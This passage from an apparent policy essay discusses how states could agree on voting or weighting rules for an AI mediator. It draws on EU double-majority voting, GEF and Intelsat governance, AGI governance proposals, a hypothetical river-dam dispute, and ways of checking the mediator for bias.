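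Equal treatment is also difficult, because it doesn't specify what the AI should treat equally. GLM-5.2 prices an hour at $6.30 in Europe and $1.10 in Africa, which treats dollars of lost income roughly equally. An AI that treated hours equally would price them the same in both places.

A mediator can test for one kind of bias without settling that question. It can give the AI the same dispute twice, swapping the states' names but leaving every population, income and loss in place. The AI's judgement of which draft is fair should stay the same, unless the names bring in a relevant fact missing from the description, such as an earlier treaty. Its forecast of which state will sign may reasonably change, since it has information about both governments.

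## What weighting rule could states agree to give an AI?

A language model that mediates without instructions applies weights that no government has approved. States could instead agree on a rule and have the AI follow it. Some states already follow voting rules that count in two ways at once, so that neither many small states nor a few big or rich ones can decide everything.

### States and people in the EU Council

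The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states meet, adopts about 80% of EU legislation by double majority. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, at least 55% of the states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against.

Counting states protects small countries, and counting people protects large ones. As Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) explain, a blocking minority must also include at least four states, which makes it harder for large countries to stop a proposal together. If only three states vote against a proposal, it passes even if they have more than 35% of the population.

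*Vote Probabilities, Thresholds and Actor Preferences* (Hosli, Plechanovová and Kaniovski, 2018) reports that when the EU had 28 members, 13.9% of the possible combinations of yes and no votes would pass a proposal, compared with 1.9% under the earlier Treaty of Nice, which required three majorities. It also calculates how the chance of passing rises if each state is more likely to vote yes.

| Chance that each state votes yes | Proposal passes under Nice rules | Proposal passes under double majority |
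|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 14% |
| 70% | 38% | 65% |
| 90% | 98% | 99% |

Governments in the Council negotiate at length before they vote, and before 2004 each of them voted yes almost 98% of the time. The rule therefore blocks few proposals in public. It may stop many more earlier, when officials drop a draft because they can see it would fail.

Some votes are close. In January 2026 EU ambassadors voted on a trade agreement with Mercosur, a bloc of South American countries. RTÉ's *Writing was on the wall prior to EU-Mercosur vote* reports that 21 states supported it, five opposed it and Belgium abstained. Using the 2014 population figures listed by Hosli and colleagues, the five opponents and Belgium had about 31% of the EU's people, just short of a blocking minority. Italy had switched to supporting the deal. If it had voted no, the seven states not in favour would have had about 45% of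 the population, enough to block the deal even though the other twenty supported it.

### Members and money in an environmental fund

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, takes into account both how many states support a decision and how much money they have contributed. Under its *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), its governing council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, any council member can require a formal vote. A decision then needs support from states that make up 60% of participants and have provided 60% of all contributions.

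Recipients need the donors' agreement to spend their money, and donors can't run the fund without a majority of its members. However, any group with more than 40% of either the states or the money can block a decision. The fund also counts all contributions since it began, so early donors keep their influence for a long time, much as early members do at the IMF.

In practice, the GEF council makes all its decisions by consensus, according to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Global Environment Facility Fund (GEF)*, so its voting record doesn't show how much the double majority would block. The rule probably still affects negotiations, because a lone objector knows the others could call a vote.

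### Seats in the European Parliament

The number of seats each country has in the European Parliament gives weight to both states and people. The European Council (2023), made up of the member states' leaders, requires the seats to be "degressively proportional", meaning that a larger country gets more seats but each of its members represents more people. Germany has the maximum of 96 seats and Luxembourg the minimum of 6, a ratio of 16 to 1, although Germany has well over 100 times as many people. Penrose's square-root rule would give a ratio of about 12 to 1, so the actual allocation between these two countries is a little closer to proportional.

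The minimum gives voters in the smallest countries meaningful representation and the maximum limits the largest country, but they also give a German's vote roughly a ninth of the weight of a Luxembourger's. The seat rule rarely blocks proposals, because a simple majority of members can usually pass one and members from the same country can vote on different sides. Ireland's government opposed the Mercosur deal, for example, but the Irish member Regina Doherty said she would vote for it. Split delegations avoid the undivided national votes that cause most of the error in two-tier voting. The Parliament can still delay agreements. According to the Centre for European Reform, a narrow majority of its members sent the Mercosur agreement to the EU's court, which could set ratification back by up to two years.

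The EU divides the seats in the European Parliament among its member states by negotiation, within legal limits, and has no formula. The European Council asked the Parliament to propose an "objective, fair, durable and transparent" method by the end of 2026. In a draft report from early 2024, the Parliament acknowledged that it had never proposed one, despite repeated requests. CEP's *Impact of Western Balkan Accession on the European Parliament* (2026) calculates that if all the Western Balkan countries joined at once, the total would exceed the legal limit of 751 seats. An AI mediator would need a formula because it would deal with different states each time, but the EU's 27 governments have found it hard to agree on one even though they already share a parliament.

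### The double majority on the river

For the five states on the river, the EU's percentages mean that a draft needs three states and about 43 million people.

| Draft | States in favour | People in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dam | 2 of 5 (40%) | 45 million of 66 million (68%) | fails, too few states |
| Low dam | 3 of 5 (60%) | 29 million of 66 million (44%) | fails, too few people |
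| Withdrawal cap | 3 of 5 (60%) | 14 million of 66 million (21%) | fails, too few people |

All three drafts fail. If individual gains and losses are the standard, the rule rightly stops the high dam and the cap, but it also stops the low dam, the only draft with a net gain. A draft would pass in only 10 of the 32 ways the five governments could vote. State A is in favour in all ten, so it has a veto.

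The EU addresses this problem when only some of its members take part in a vote. A blocking minority must then include at least one more state than the smallest number that could hold more than 35% of the participants' population. A alone has 55% of the river's people, so that number would be one, and A would need one ally to block a draft. The three drafts would still fail, since at least two states oppose each of them.

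The clause does change what the mediator should do next. Without it, the low dam can pass only if the mediator compensates A. Compensating E instead costs far less, and under the clause that is enough for the draft to pass by four states to one. But A can still refuse to sign, so this works only if the other four can build and run the dam without A.

### Who would run a shared AI?

Whoever controls an AI can change the rule it applies, so states would also have to agree on who controls it. Some of the most detailed proposals are for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. These proposals are not about mediation, but they also have to divide votes among countries.

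The philosopher William MacAskill takes as his model Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" in which countries vote in proportion to the equity they hold:

- The United States gets 52%.
- Eight other founders share 15%. They are the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.
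- Countries in good standing share 10%, half of it equally and half by population.
- Other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23%, though companies get no votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, including the limits on how the AI should behave, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The nine founders together have 67% of the votes, just enough to make these decisions without anyone else. If all 193 UN members shared the 10% pool, India would get about 0.9% from it. The project's board has seats only for countries with more than 1% of the investment, so India would have to buy more equity to get a seat.

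MacAskill defends these numbers by arguing that the United States would not accept much less, and that the likely alternative is an AGI over which other countries have no control. His plan would give them some control, because half the data centres would be outside the United States and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. He also wants the treaty to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. He concedes that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

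Most governments could also object that they would have no part in writing the rule but would suffer great economic harm if they rejected it. To be in good standing, a country has to stop training the most advanced models, and one that refuses loses all trade related to AI. MacAskill's plan offers the countries left out a share of the profits and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty, but they would depend on the founders to keep that promise.

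The original Intelsat, founded in 1964 by the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, began with similar terms (MacAskill and Hadshar 2025, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*). Votes were based on each country's expected use of the satellite system. The United States started with 60.1%, partly because the calculation included long-distance calls within a country, such as those to Hawaii. Important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share, so the United States had to get support from at least some European members. The Americans had chosen not to negotiate through the UN or with developing countries, which they expected to ask for one vote per country.

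The founders had promised to renegotiate, and the agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the system. MacAskill's plan similarly calls for a new agreement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. But American leaders in the 1960s expected their technological lead to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar note that if the American lead in AI grows instead, the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control. The excluded countries would then depend on a renegotiation in which they had even less bargaining power.

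In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes governing AGI through shares in companies instead of a treaty organisation. People, funds and governments anywhere could buy shares in the firms that develop AGI, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. The firms would obey the laws of their host country, which would promise not to seize them. Bostrom argues that this would be quicker to set up than a new international body, and that rivals with a stake in the project would have less reason to sabotage it.

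Bostrom also compares it with a project run by the American government alone, which would exclude about 96% of the world's people. On the Gini coefficient, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, such a project scores 0.96 even if all Americans have equal shares in it. He estimates that the world's share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92. The improvement is therefore small, and it could disappear if some shares carry extra votes. One of his illustrations includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each and ordinary shares with one. If founders' shares made up 1% of the total and the rest were ordinary, the founders' shares would carry 91% of the votes.

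Bostrom acknowledges that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, but says governments and charities could buy shares for them. This may not help much if a government has to choose between buying shares and buying vaccines. The model gives richer people more weight, as Negishi weights do.

Votes over an AI's budget and security shouldn't determine how it weighs states' interests when it mediates, for the same reason that paying for the high dam wouldn't make A's interests count for more.

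### One rule or several results?

If the AI follows a single published rule, states know what to expect and the AI has a way to choose among drafts. But every rule disadvantages some state, which can then reject the mediator along with the draft. The AI could instead report several results side by side. For the low dam, it would tell delegations that three of five states would benefit, that these states have 44% of the people, and that the total gain is 10.5 million units. The delegations could then see exactly what they disagreed about.

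Each delegation would probably quote the figure that suited it, and an AI with forty drafts would still have to choose which ones to show. It could present the top draft under each of the agreed rules, which avoids ranking the rules. But the list of rules then works as a set of weights. If two of the four rules depend on population and one counts states equally, large states get two chances to have their preferred draft shown. States would have to negotiate the list as carefully as a formula. Presenting several drafts still seems the better option for a first attempt, because governments can accept a list of results without admitting that any one way of counting is right.

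### When to fix the weights

States could agree on the weights before any dispute arises, when none of them knows whom the rule will favour. This makes agreement easier, and talks don't have to start with an argument about the weights. But a single rule for every subject will suit some subjects badly, because how much weight a state's population should get depends on how much its citizens agree about the subject.

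If the parties choose weights for each dispute, they can take such differences into account. But they will also know which weights would win them the case, so negotiating the weights may just repeat the dispute. A reasonable compromise is to agree in advance on a few rules for broad subjects, such as rivers, fisheries and shared costs, and to give each rule an expiry date. The EU allocates seats in its parliament for one five-year term at a time. Expiry dates would help states avoid the IMF's problem with outdated shares.

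### The right to refuse

If states can reject the result, they risk little by accepting the rule and are protected if the AI makes a serious mistake. But, as with consensus, the state with the least to lose from failure can hold out for better terms. Making the result binding would remove that state's advantage, but few governments would accept a machine as an adjudicator.

In the EU, states that come close to a blocking minority cannot block a decision but can ask to postpone it, according to EU Monitor's *European Council decides by qualified majority*. Transport & Environment's *New Council voting means Germany not just Europe's reluctant paymaster* puts the threshold for this at 19.2% of the EU's population and adds that a simple majority can end the delay. An AI mediator could copy this by giving a state that refuses a draft a fixed period to explain why and propose changes. The state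 could still refuse the draft when the period ends.

The right to walk away is of little use to a state if others punish it for doing so. States that agree to use the mediator could therefore promise not to retaliate on unrelated matters, such as access to AI, when another party walks away.

### Protecting the people who would lose most

None of the common weighting rules protects a small group from a severe loss. Adding up everyone's gains and losses rules out the high dam only because the gains are small. If everyone in A and C gained 2 units instead of 1, the total would be +29.5 million, and the dam would pass even though 2 million people would still lose their land.

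States could tell the AI never to propose a draft under which any group loses more than a set amount without its consent. This would protect the people in the valley, but it would also let a few hundred people stop a scheme that millions needed, or demand an enormous sum for agreeing to it. Whenever governments disliked a draft, they might also claim that it would severely harm some group.

Requiring compensation for them, at a level set by independent assessors, avoids most of these problems. The people in the valley would lose 60 million units in all. In the original case, A and C would gain only 45 million, which wouldn't cover the compensation. If they gained 90 million, they could compensate everyone who lost and still be better off. Compensation works less well for the loss of a graveyard or a holy place, for which no payment may be enough. For such losses, the states could require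 consent and accept that this will sometimes block a useful project.

### Checking that the AI follows the rule

The Council of the EU publishes a voting calculator on its website. Anyone can choose a voting rule, select the participating states, enter their votes and see whether a proposal passes. An AI mediator should make its weighting as easy to check. The language model could write drafts and estimate their effects, while a short, ordinary program applied the weights. If the mediator published its estimates for each state, a delegation could recalculate the weighted total in a spreadsheet.

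This would catch an error in the weights but not a bias in the estimates. If an AI valued a flooded farm in one country at half its true worth, it would halve that farmer's weight, and the arithmetic would still be correct. Delegations would need to see and challenge the evidence for every figure. They could also swap the states' names, as in the test for bias, and run the case many times.

Someone could also replace the model between the test and the talks. To prevent this, the parties could agree on one version and record a cryptographic fingerprint of its files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Before every session, inspectors from each side could check that the fingerprint still matches. Where the evidence is secret, the inspectors could also check the calculation without passing the figures to their governments.

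Openness also makes it easier for delegations to test false submissions on their own copies. The states could reduce this risk by handing in their submissions before they get access to the full system, and they could still rerun the case afterwards. Checking the calculations cannot reveal a good draft that the AI failed to write, so each state should also have the right to add its own drafts.

### Why the developer's nationality matters

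A government has power over companies on its territory, so a company's home country matters even though it has been a poor guide to which states the company's models favour. Bostrom notes that the American government can place its own employees in defence contractors' facilities, control what the contractors share with foreigners, and invoke the Defense Production Act to make them put its orders first. He expects a government would want full access to the best models if AI became critical to national security.

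A delegation from a rival country would want to know whether a foreign government could read its confidential messages to the mediator, alter the model, or switch it off during the talks. The developer can't fully resolve these concerns with a promise, because the law may require the company to break that promise or to keep quiet.

The parties could run the model in a country they all trust, on computers the developer can't reach. Bostrom suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys and having the data centres run only while enough of those countries keep sending signed messages. In MacAskill's plan, each founder holds part of the encrypted model, and two thirds of the founders have to agree before anyone can decrypt it. Both schemes make it harder for the host to take over the system, but neither would reveal a bias the developer had built in.

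As a further check, models from two rival countries could separately estimate the effects of each draft. If their estimates differed widely, a human mediator would examine the evidence. Agreement would be only limited evidence that the estimates were right, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistakes.

### Would powerful states accept less?

Sceptics can object that states accept only weights that mirror their power. The veto in the Security Council and the American veto at the IMF support this objection. So do the plans for AGI, in which MacAskill gave the United States 52% largely because he thought it would reject anything lower.

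Yet powerful states have sometimes accepted less voting power. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–19 December 2025* (2025), the GEF at first used the World Bank's system, in which votes depend on each country's share of the bank's capital. Developing countries called for democratic decision-making, and in 1994 a double majority rule let them block decisions too. The United States accepted a 40% cap on its voting share at Intelsat. Under the EU's Nice rules, Poland had 27 votes to Germany's 29, with less than half as many people. It gave up that advantage when it agreed to replace those rules with a double majority.

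In each case, the states that gave way got something in return. GEF donors can still block any formal vote if they vote together. The Americans got their satellite network quickly, on terms that suited them for its first years. Poland got the new rule delayed until November 2014, as the EU Delegation to Bosnia and Herzegovina noted, and successfully lobbied for the right to suspend decisions. These cases suggest that a strong state might accept less weight than its power could win if it kept some protection against the worst outcomes, but they don't suggest that it would let an AI weight interests purely by need.

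States give up less by using a mediator than they did under any of these institutions, because they can refuse a result they dislike. But a strong state may see no reason to use a mediator that gives a weak neighbour equal attention when it could pressure that neighbour in private. It has more reason to accept such a mediator when it needs the neighbour's cooperation. The United States could launch satellites without help in the 1960s, but for a global network it needed ground stations in other countries and their agreement on radio frequencies. An upstream state that only wants to keep its water doesn't need this kind of cooperation from the state downstream. If it also wants to sell electricity there, or to send ships to the sea, it has something to gain from terms that its neighbour considers fair.
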